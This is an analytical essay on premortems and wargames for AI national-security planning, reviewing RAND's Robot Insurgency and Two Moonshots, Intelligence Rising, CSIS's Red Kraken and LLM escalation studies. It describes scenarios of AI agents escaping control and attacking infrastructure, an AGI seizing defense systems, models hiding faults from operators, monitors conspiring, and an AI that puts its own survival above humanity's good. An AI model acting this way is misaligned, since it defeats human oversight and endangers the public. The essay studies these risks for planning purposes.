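| *AI National Security Scenarios* | Countries decline because they adopt AI too slowly, or AI powers go to war | A rogue superintelligence escapes control, or AI gradually displaces human decision-makers | One unconstrained actor uses AI to impose a global tyranny |
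| *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* | Authoritarian states gain power over democracies | AI disempowers people or harms them on a large scale | Criminals or terrorists misuse AI, a few people take over, or many smaller troubles combine |
| Jackson | A rival that handles accidents better overtakes the leader | AI systems cause accidents, or disrupt infrastructure to get more power for themselves | People misuse AI, or job losses provoke a violent backlash |

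All four include the AI itself as a danger, but imagining failure deserves little credit for that. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was warning about uncontrolled AI long before they wrote. They consider uncontrolled AI the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and would rather halt development than have America win. Mitre had also mentioned the danger to the Senate two months earlier.

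*It's 2030* points out that the causes of failure interact, so a remedy for one can make another more likely. For example, restricting the best models to a few trusted users makes them harder for terrorists to misuse, but it also concentrates power in those users' hands. A project manager who fixes the causes on Klein's list one at a time could easily miss these interactions.

If advanced AI turns out badly, the essay's author expects a "hot mess" with no single cause. In one scenario, job losses turn the public against AI, and the backlash slows the building of data centers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and withdraws new models from general use. Development continues in secret, and misaligned models inside the laboratories occasionally act in the outside world without permission. These incidents reveal how capable the secret models have become.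 China starts its own secret program, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The disaster could not be blamed on the rival or the AI alone.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a story from Marine Corps University Press, connects the two more directly. An American AGI begs the country's leaders for unrestricted access to all defense systems, insisting that only it can stop a Chinese AGI from destroying the free world. On 27 May 2030 it takes total control of those systems, and the officials' fear of China has made them less safe.

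*It's 2030* argues that a deliberate takeover is less likely than such stories suggest. It says that today's models misread a task or pursue it too eagerly, but do not generally pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. One model can therefore monitor another with little danger that the two will conspire. The essay acknowledges that this could change as models become more capable, and recommends watching for it throughout training. A ministry that relies on AI monitors should include a conspiracy involving those monitors among the failures its premortem has to explain.

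Jackson makes the argument most likely to persuade someone who cares only about winning. His four futures all assume that AI brings large benefits, and differ in how much damage it does. He considers accidents inevitable when unpredictable systems act quickly inside complicated networks, so the winner is whoever gains the most after subtracting the losses from accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that one country adopts AI at once, gains 100 a year and loses 60 to accidents. A more careful country starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses only 20. Its net gain is 70 a year to the leader's 40, so it overtakes the leader during the leader's fifth year. Speed is therefore not always decisive, though if the leader lost only 20 a year to accidents, the careful country would never catch up.

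### Plausible is not the same as likely

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn against using fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do, and they include worst-case planning among the tools they criticize. Their warning also applies to premortems. A detailed story is easier to believe than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. If a disaster needs six events in a row, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all six happening is only about 26 percent. A premortem identifies possible causes of failure but not their probabilities, so someone still has to estimate those before the ministry spends money on prevention.

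Another problem is that a team told to explain a failure will always find an explanation. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem for forecasts that partly deals with this. In it, a language model is told to imagine first that the consensus forecast was much too high, then that it was much too low, and to explain both mistakes. A ministry could do the same with loss of control. The planners would first explain how an AI system escaped although everyone had thought it unlikely, then how they had wasted ten years and a lot of money guarding against an escape that never happened.

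### Who is in the room

A premortem, however it is run, can only produce causes that at least one participant can think of. Suppose there are *n* participants, and each independently has a chance *p* of naming a particular cause. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one names it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In a hypothetical premortem, an ordinary defense planner has a 1 percent chance of naming a fairly specific cause of failure, such as an AI agent that learned during training to hide faults from its operators, and a specialist in AI alignment has a 50 percent chance. A group of twelve planners would name it about 11 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). Replacing two of them with specialists would raise the chance to about 77 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5² ≈ 0.77). It would take 148 planners to reach the same chance without specialists.

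The specialists matter less if the planners already know about the danger. If each of the twelve planners had a 10 percent chance of naming the cause, at least one would name it about 72 percent of the time, and adding the two specialists would raise that only to 91 percent. The 10 percent figure is probably closer to the truth for loss of control in general, which many national security practitioners already worry about. The lower chance per planner seems more realistic for the particular ways control could be lost.

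The formula also assumes that the participants think independently, which planners don't do if they attended the same staff college, read the same estimates and worked in the same offices. In an extreme case, all twelve took the same course, and there is a 1 percent chance that the course covered this cause. Either they all name it or none of them does, so the group's chance is 1 percent instead of 11, even though each planner's own chance is still 1 percent. In Klein's method, participants write silently, which stops them from copying one another during the meeting but doesn't remove the effects of twenty years of shared training.

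Specialists have the same problem. If two come from the same laboratory and would name exactly the same causes, the chance falls from 77 percent to about 55 percent, and the second specialist adds practically nothing. A ministry with room for two should probably invite an alignment researcher and someone who investigates industrial accidents. It should also not read too much into the alignment researcher naming misalignment, since someone in that field is likely to name it anyway.

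## Playing the adversary in AI exercises

People who plan against an opponent can prepare only for the moves they think of. In adversary role-play, someone else makes the opponent's decisions and tries to win. In experiments, this correctly predicted the decisions of parties to real disputes about twice as often as careful thought did. But RAND's exercises about Chinese AI had nobody play China, and designers who do include that role have to decide what China wants.

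### How a game works

Each player starts with a role brief, a short description of who they are and how they got into the situation. In a game about a border crisis, the brief for the opposing defense minister might explain that he lost a war ten years ago and that his president punishes bad news. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), a review of role-play as a forecasting method, advises players to read about their role before they read about the situation. The person playing the minister then sees the crisis from the minister's point of view from the start.

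The brief may also set goals, or the players may choose their own. The minister might care more about keeping his job than about holding the border. The player gets only the information a real minister would have, so he knows, but the other side doesn't, that half his drones cannot fly in the cold.

The players then take turns to move. Some games let them try anything they can describe, while others make them pick from a menu or share out a fixed number of points. After each round an umpire decides what happened, using written rules, dice or expert judgment.

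In a game about AI, the umpire usually decides whether anyone can lose control of it. If a minister in the game orders his drones to hold their fire, they obey unless a rule or the umpire's decision prevents it. A player may suggest that the drones have stopped obeying, but this happens in the game only if the umpire agrees.

### Role-play as a forecast

Most of the evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from Kesten Green, then at Victoria University in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton business school. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green used six real conflicts, including labor and commercial disputes. People read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 290 participants did this with no special method. Another 21 were game theorists, who study conflict mathematically. Students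 acted out the five conflicts in which the parties dealt with each other, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, repeated the comparison with eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested the common advice to imagine yourself in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to do this for nine conflicts. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

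| Method | Five conflicts (2002) | Eight conflicts (2004) | Nine conflicts (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 27 | 32 | – |
| Game theorists | 28 | 31 | – |
| Role thinking | – | – | 31 (experts), 33 (students) |
| Role-play | 61 | 62 | 60 |

In the 2011 study, thinking hard about the other side was barely more accurate than guessing, which would have been right about 28 percent of the time. This is probably because each party's decision depends on what the other has just done. A union leader who arrives ready to settle may call a strike because the manager was rude to him. Such a chain of reactions is hard to work out alone, but two players produce one by responding to each other.

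The three results of about 60 percent are weaker evidence together than they appear. Green's 2004 paper reports 105 role-play forecasts, but they cover only eight conflicts, five of them from his earlier research. If role-play happens to suit those five, it will look accurate each time they are used. The same two supporters of role-play also did most of the research.

Game theorists could object that forecasting particular disputes was not their job. A 2009 blog review, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, notes that not all of them recommend using game theory for this. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) replied to doubts about fairness by arguing that biases in Green's first study had favored the game theorists.

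A bigger worry for a defense ministry is that the results may not carry over to China. The students had a short list of possible decisions, which a planner doesn't have. The review of role-play finds it most effective when two parties respond to a large change. AGI would certainly be a large change, but it would involve several governments and companies. A student can also imagine a union leader fairly easily, but the British military wants people who play an opponent to have expert knowledge of it, which is probably wise when the opponent is the Chinese Politburo. Even with expert players, a method that is right 60 percent of the time will often be wrong.

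### Millennium Challenge 2002

Role-play can help only if the sponsor lets the opposing player win. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise with more than 13,000 people that was supposed to test new ideas about fast, networked warfare. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who taught Jim Miller about premortems, commanded the opposing force, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf.

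The American side expected to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When the Americans issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation he sank more than a dozen American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The command restored the destroyed fleet and continued the exercise. That decision is easier to defend than its critics suggest. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that a force killed on the first day learns nothing from the rest of the exercise, and thousands of real troops were waiting to practice a landing.

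The organizers' next steps are harder to excuse. According to Zenko, they told Van Riper to switch on his air-defense radars, so that American aircraft could destroy them, and not to shoot at the planes carrying troops. When he discovered that his staff were getting instructions that contradicted his own, he gave up command. Joint Forces Command admitted in its final report that the restrictions on his side had scripted an American victory.

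The command could have learned useful things about the plan from Van Riper on the first day if it had accepted some embarrassment, but it had developed the ideas it was testing and wanted them to work. The Department of War would be in the same position if it sponsored an exercise on whether it can control the AI it is fielding so quickly. It could get the result it wanted without silencing anyone, because an umpire could rule that the system behaved as intended.

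### Do Chinese leaders want AGI?

A player with complete freedom can still misrepresent the adversary. American companies often talk about reaching AGI first, so an American designer may give the Chinese player the same goal without noticing that it is an assumption. This would be mirror-imaging, though by 2026 there was considerable evidence both for and against China having that goal.

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that top leaders had not made it a national target. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called "AI+" to spread AI through the economy. Professor Gong Ke told a panel at Davos that the plan does not mention AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. He added that the government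 understands AGI's importance but puts more weight on adoption.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots. One reason it gives is that American export controls make it nearly impossible for those companies to match the computing power of their American rivals. That weakens the case that China doesn't want to race for AGI, since a country that wanted to but lacked the computing power might behave in much the same way.

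The strongest case on the other side is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025. China's national AI plan of 2017 already listed general models as a research goal. In 2020 the city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures that included exploring new paths to AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the initiative in AI, and that September the chief executive of Alibaba called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

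Some of this evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The Jamestown article treats the AI+ plan as a commitment to AGI, although the term never appears in the plan that Gong described. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of it, with more than 120 companies taking part, but the organizers may have wanted useful factory software rather than AGI.

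Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how important AGI is to Beijing. China's new five-year plan, published in March, was the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). This suggests that AGI is becoming more important to Beijing, but also that it was less central before than Jamestown claimed. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

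Later in the year, The Wire China published a rebuttal of the view that China doesn't care about AGI, citing powerful new models from the Chinese developers of Kimi and GLM. The models are good evidence of what Chinese laboratories want, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo wants. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) found that officials in September were still preoccupied with AI that people use throughout the economy and that the state can monitor and steer.

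CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), the most balanced assessment, concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. A good role brief would therefore tell the Chinese player to seek widespread AI that the Communist Party controls, and let the player decide whether to race for AGI. A leader with that goal might worry a great deal about AI that disobeys, a concern that a brief to "reach AGI first" would obscure.

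Getting the brief wrong could also be dangerous outside the game. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. If American officials practice often enough against an imaginary Chinese sprint to AGI, they may come to read ambiguous evidence as a real one and consider attacking first.

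### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

In RAND's Two Moonshots, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for government support, saying its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI. RAND ran the exercise six times.

In the RAND series by Predd and colleagues, all the players were on the American side, acting as the Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers. The Chinese decision and the American company were both injects, scripted elements introduced by the organizers, and nobody played the people who had made the Chinese decision. The game had no points to win, but the players had to recommend a course of action to the president, which tends to favor proposals to act.

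Many of the proposals were about speed. Predd and colleagues report that players often favored more investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give AI companies access to secret government data. Players who thought that whoever reached AGI first would keep a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures and were prepared to bypass the government's normal procedures to get them. But players also discussed how the government could check the script's Chinese timetable and the American company's claim.

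The players also disagreed about the main danger. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Neither of the two main injects involves an AI that misbehaves, so the concern about safety seems to have come from the players. This suggests that an exercise about a rival can produce findings about more than the rival.

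It does not count as a discovery in the strong sense, because Mitre had already told the Senate about loss of control. The players who wanted an understanding with China had no way to find out whether China would accept one. They were role thinking, by Green and Armstrong's definition. RAND could have learned more by putting China specialists in another room with their own secret brief and letting the Americans send them an offer.

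Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times, uses the same American committee. It starts with a Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations, so the rival is again part of the premise. Players who concluded that the United States must respond to China were reacting to what the designers had given them. A conclusion that Beijing might lose control of the Chinese system would have been much more interesting.

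### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising lets a team play China. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and later gained rules. Four or more teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, that are trying to build what the designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

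TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The rules reward getting more powerful AI, so teams try to accumulate researchers, data and computing power, and safety research takes resources away from that. In the turn when human-level systems were within reach, nobody spent anything on safety. The moderator warned the players that this made a catastrophe a matter of time, but they carried on. In the game's 2027, one team released a model without being sure it was safe, and it improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

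The escape resulted from the game's premise that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, a belief TIME describes as "baked into the game's rules". Because the game assumes this danger, it can't show that AI will escape. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about wanting to raise awareness of catastrophic risk as well as to explore possible futures.

The players largely chose how to respond to the danger. In many games, those playing companies stressed safety when they talked to governments and neglected it in private. Teams constantly stole one another's models. They generally formed blocs along national lines, and a bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and easy to cheat on. The players turned a game about unsafe AI into a contest between states, which made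 the AI less safe. A defense ministry can learn more from that effect than from how the games ended.

There are reasons to be careful with it. Players face no real consequences when humanity dies in the game, so a real president might be more cautious. The lessons come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who mostly describe what happened "often" or "typically" without giving counts. The facilitators also noticed that Americans who had played a president from one party were not good at switching quickly to a president from the other. Playing the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party is presumably even harder for them.

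The White House has played a similar game in secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started an interagency process to prepare for AGI, in which officials played American and Chinese actions against each other in the Situation Room. The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, along with representatives of the director of national intelligence. Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. He now says officials must take the possibility of dramatic misalignment "extremely seriously", but he hasn't said he learned this from the game.

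### Do government seats produce state rivalry?

A natural objection to exercises like Two Moonshots is that the choice of players determines the findings. If every player represents a government department, they will discuss what governments do, and most of what governments worry about is other governments. No player has the job of explaining how the model learned its goals. The final report then presents state rivalry as a finding of the exercise, when it came from the choice of players.

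Other exercises suggest that the events designers write into a scenario (injects) matter more than the roles they assign, and that players in government roles can focus on something other than a rival if the scenario provides it. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In all three sessions, they spent much of their time on when to declare a national emergency and how to act against a company their own state had funded. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the American committee likewise faces an AI as the threat.

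Who plays may still affect which concerns come up. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 other games in RAND's series, which were about economic and social disruption and had players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every one, players warned that AI could put whole categories of people out of work faster than existing support could cope. But those games had different scenarios as well as different players, so nobody can tell which mattered. A fair test would run Two Moonshots with the usual officials, then again with AI engineers in place of some of them, and count how often each group raised loss of control before anyone else mentioned it.

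The usual argument for choosing government officials as players is a good one when an exercise is meant to rehearse a response. Governments command armed forces, negotiate treaties and can compel companies to act, while novelists and philosophers might produce excellent ideas that no department has the power to carry out. The argument is less persuasive when the purpose is to find dangers, because the people with the authority to act on a danger are not necessarily the ones who would spot it.

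An AI exercise needs players besides governments. If an American company's model escapes, the company's engineers will probably be the first to know and the only people who understand the system. An exercise could keep every government seat and add one for the company's head of engineering, with a private brief on what her tests have found and what her shareholders want.

The kinds of exercises sponsors commission may be harder to change than who plays which role in them. CNAS lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control as one of five ways AGI could affect the balance of power between the United States and China, but its main recommendations include only one exercise, on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI.

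People who run these exercises, whichever danger they choose, also need to be careful about what they announce afterwards. Lawson (2026) complains in *The Day After 2* that the news media treat a scenario about an AI catastrophe as evidence that one is coming, as they did for years with cyberattack scenarios. The same mistake is possible with a scenario about a Chinese AGI program.

### Language models as opposing players

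Human opponents are expensive, so few exercises can bring them back fifty times. Language models can play a scenario repeatedly, so it should be possible to tell whether a result was a fluke. The models also follow their instructions very closely, as League and Dawson (2026) seem to have found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*.

League and Dawson had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players chose their own aims and staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear strikes.

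This was surprising, because the researcher Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his simulations. One explanation for such results is that models are trained on much more writing about deterrence and coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suggest instead that the objectives in a game cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and Payne's players, unlike theirs, had specified goals and chose moves from a menu. They admit they can't tell which of these two differences mattered.

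Even so, a designer should treat the objective in a model's brief as one of the strongest injects in the game. If a model playing China is briefed to win the race to AGI, a race in the game is a poor guide to what China would do. It would be worth also running the game with the milder brief that the evidence from 2026 supports and comparing the results.

Members of Congress played against an AI representing Beijing on 21 July 2026, in an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the opponent as a custom agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Each side spread tokens over ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo, and won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other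 side.

The agent concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports, then on logistics software that the Americans had left exposed. CSIS takes this as a sign of how Beijing might slow an American mobilization. It may be, but anyone who understood the rules would have concentrated their attacks, whatever their nationality. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 30 tokens and the Americans put three on every target. Beijing needs six to win a target, so it can win five by concentrating its tokens but none by putting three on each.

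In this game, AI is a tool for Beijing and a target in America, but it can't act on its own. That is a little odd, because the article begins with OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face that same month, an attack that no government ordered. The designers had probably finished the game before they heard about the attack. Outsiders can't check whether any of the lawmakers brought it up, because the organizers asked reporters to leave before play began (Defense One, 2026).

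Nobody has yet shown how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. CSIS says the exercise did, but nobody compared the agent's moves with what Beijing did in a similar crisis. An agent trained on operations that analysts have documented may also be best at repeating them, whereas the main reason to play an adversary is to find out what it might do next.

Researchers could test such agents with Green's method by giving them the start of a real conflict and seeing whether they reach the real decision. But a language model's training data may include how the conflict ended, so researchers would have to use disputes that began after its training or disguise old ones well enough that the model can't identify them. They would then compare its accuracy with the students' 60 percent.

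## Exercises in which the AI itself is the threat

In the Taiwan game that CSIS ran for members of Congress, AI could schedule cargo or come under attack, but it could not disobey. A few other exercises make disobedient AI the opponent. The best documented is RAND's Robot Insurgency. Its players first asked whether China had attacked the United States, but once they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, every group wanted China's help.

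### How Robot Insurgency works

RAND's "Day After" exercises simulate a national crisis in two hours and need no preparation, so busy officials can attend and RAND can repeat a scenario with different people. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee, speaking for their departments without having to imitate any real secretary. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and an expert briefs everyone on the crisis. The players discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, then recommend a course of action to the president. The scenario then moves forward in time, usually to a worse situation, and the players repeat the process.

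The format rests on Predd and colleagues' view that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the government will probably make most of its policy in reaction to crises. The government can still prepare for those crises, so note-takers record what the players needed to know, which tools they lacked and which plans they wished already existed.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, an unknown attacker has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people in Los Angeles are dead, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The players discuss who is responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

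A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They have no known motives, and they don't communicate.

RAND ran four sessions over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The first three sessions had two, three and one officials, and the fourth had the remaining eleven and no analysts. Predd and colleagues mostly pool the results, so readers can't tell whether the group of officials reasoned differently from the groups of analysts. RAND also looked for officials first in offices that deal with AI and then asked for recommendations, so many of the players had probably already heard of rogue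 AI.

### China as suspect and partner

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop Beijing from acting elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had gone rogue, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

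The players described these responses as mutually exclusive, but the last two, a coalition against terrorists and a joint effort against a rogue AI, both need Beijing's cooperation. A president who confused terrorists with a rogue AI could therefore correct the mistake fairly easily. Confusing either with a Chinese attack would be much worse, because the president couldn't send a fleet toward the Taiwan Strait and ask Beijing for its network logs at the same time.

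A small change in an intelligence estimate could reverse the president's decision, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the players think there is a 60 percent chance that China attacked and a 40 percent chance that the AI agents acted alone. Mobilizing against China if it is innocent does 100 units of damage, because it drives away the most useful partner and might start a war. Asking China for help if it is guilty does 60, because it gives Beijing time. The expected damage is 0.4 × 100 = 40 from mobilizing and 0.6 × 60 = 36 from cooperating, so the president should ask China for help even though it is probably guilty. If the chance that China attacked rises to 65 percent, the figures become 35 and 39, and the president should mobilize. Understandably, players in every session wanted the government to get better at attribution.

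The suspects can also overlap, because the rogue agent might have escaped from a Chinese laboratory, or from Chinese hackers who had sent it to attack a much smaller target. China would then be partly to blame and would also employ the only engineers who understood the system. The players seem to have recognized some of this, because they asked for ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

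The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them toward aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. A real committee might therefore feel the strongest pressure to act in the first few hours, when it knew least about who was responsible.

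### Fighting an opponent with no known motives

Many players thought that the United States could do very little about the agents because in the scenario they had already spread almost everywhere. Every group wanted to shut down only the infected machines but doubted that the government could. Officials would first need to know which robots and control systems were in use, and then reach the companies that built or ran them, some of them abroad. The players were also unsure which infrastructure to protect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors.

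Some players proposed building physical off switches into machines, which would help if an agent had taken over the software meant to obey a shutdown command. In two sessions, RAND also asked players what the government could have done before the crisis, and there they worried about security and civil rights. The switches would let officials, or anyone who stole the codes, turn off many properly working robots as well as rogue ones.

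Every group wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would presumably destroy a lot of the equipment the players were trying to save.

The players badly wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve, and asked for research on the motives and psychology of rogue AI. Their proposal to capture and study copies of the AI model was a promising start. Unlike interrogators with a prisoner, engineers can question a copy a thousand times under slightly different conditions, though they need to remember that it may behave differently during a test.

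In all four sessions, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would take more AI, and they wanted a plan to develop and deploy it quickly during the crisis. They may well be right, because people are too slow to chase software across the world's networks. But these players had just heard about AI that nobody could control, and their plan depended on the new AI being obedient. The exercise could easily have strengthened the views of players who already believed that America must build AI faster.

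Every group of players considered cooperation with Beijing vital, and wanted diplomats to set up a back channel about rogue AI beforehand, since a week is too short to build one from nothing. The players also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter it. Washington and Moscow combined cooperation and deterrence in 1963, when they set up a hotline while each had nuclear missiles aimed at the other. The request for deterrence shows that the players still had the rivalry in mind even after they learned that no state was behind the attack.

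### What the players added

Loss of control was an inject, so the players deserve no credit for raising it. Predd and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into" it because people regularly discuss it as a national security risk, and Mitre had already described it to senators that March. The exercise can still count as surfacing something in the weaker sense, which applies when officials have neglected a known danger, because the players said that the United States had neither thought through a response plan nor built what it would need to carry one out.

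It is harder to tell who thought of everything else, because the players' fictional staffs gave them courses of action. RAND's synopsis of the first turn already mentions military options against "implicated state actors" and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. A player who suspected China, suspected an AI or proposed a shutdown may have got the idea from the briefing. Predd and colleagues also don't report how many players suspected a rogue AI before the second turn. If the briefing had not mentioned AI agents, that number would be the best evidence of whether officials think of the danger by themselves.

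An idea supplied by the designers would probably have come up in all four sessions, so ideas that came up in only one or two look like the players' own. Only one group pointed out that agents loose in the world's networks would probably have compromised telephones and email too, so the government could not trust the messages it was using to organize its response. Two groups chose to discuss the public. Some of their players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The number of sessions is imperfect evidence, because RAND made small changes to the scenario between them and all four groups could also raise an idea because it is obvious.

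The warning about communications is a good candidate for an unprompted finding, but it is unlikely to be new, because people who plan for cyberwar have worried for decades about losing their own networks. The back channel isn't very original either, since American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The most valuable result is the conflict between the possible responses. The designers had put attribution on the agenda, but according to Predd and colleagues, the players themselves noted that choosing the best response to one culprit meant giving up the best response to another. This finding counts as unprompted only if the designers hadn't planned for the players to notice the conflict.

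RAND initiated this research itself and paid for it with its own income and gifts. The donors include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and several of them have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations". Even if that is true, donors could still affect which questions RAND has the money to study. Their interests might help explain why the rogue-AI scenario exists, but they do much less to explain why players facing a rogue AI wanted to call Beijing.

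### RAND's other scenarios

The four published sessions of Robot Insurgency are a small part of a large RAND series. According to Girven, who works on the exercises, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

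The reports that followed in 2026 mostly concern people who misuse AI, or the economic disruption it causes. In Viral Uplift, an exercise that RAND reported on in April, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design. The virus causes a pandemic, and states and other groups then race to get similar weapons. The AI in this scenario does what people ask of it. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants, whose most urgent request was for better monitoring of new diseases.

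The AI is just as obedient in RAND's European sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where criminals misuse FlowGPT, a government-backed model. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards as "open weights", which anyone can download and run. The players have some influence over the first company because the state funded it, but they have none over a file that is already on thousands of computers. An escaped AI would pose much the same problem, except that here criminals are giving the orders.

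Girven and the Robot Insurgency report both promised a comparison across scenarios. RAND doesn't appear to have published one, apart from the joint report on two economic scenarios, but the individual reports allow a crude comparison. In Two Moonshots, players needed credible checks on technical claims and a fast way to analyze AI threats. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted to study the agents quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies. The European officials wanted to judge a model's risks without relying on its developer, whose own assessment RAND calls "potentially biased". So players wanted much the same thing whether the danger was China, criminals or the AI itself. A government unsure which threat to prioritize could start by hiring people who can examine how a model works.

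A duller explanation for the agreement is that RAND's note-takers go into sessions looking for missing capabilities, and that a committee facing a technology it doesn't understand is bound to ask for better analysis. A new set of Robot Insurgency sessions could test whether better analysis would help. RAND planned to let some players analyze and attribute the attack quickly, and to start others with better-protected infrastructure, then see how much each advantage helped. If players who knew at once that the culprit was an AI still could not stop it, money would probably be better spent on off switches and backup systems than on attribution. No results from these sessions seem to be public.

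### Giving the AI a player

Nobody plays the agents in Robot Insurgency, and the players can't threaten them or bargain with them. In the tabletop exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, someone does play the AI. The exercise follows the timetable of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI speeds up AI research so much that superhuman systems exist by the end of 2027.

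In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes being assigned to play the AI. The roughly dozen participants included a president, a chief of staff and a man who represented the entire field of AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, in which the AI became more capable and better at training its successors. Adler first had to roll dice to find out what the AI valued. It wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

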